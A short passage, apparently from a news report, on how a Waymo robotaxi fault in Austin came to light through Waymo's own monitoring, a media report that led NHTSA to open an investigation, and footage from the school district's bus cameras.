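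Outsiders also helped discover the problem. Waymo's monitoring detected a case on 22 September 2025, and its engineers traced the fault. But NHTSA opened its investigation because of a media report, and the evidence from Austin came from cameras on the school district's buses. A district without such cameras would have had far less evidence to show Waymo or the regulator.
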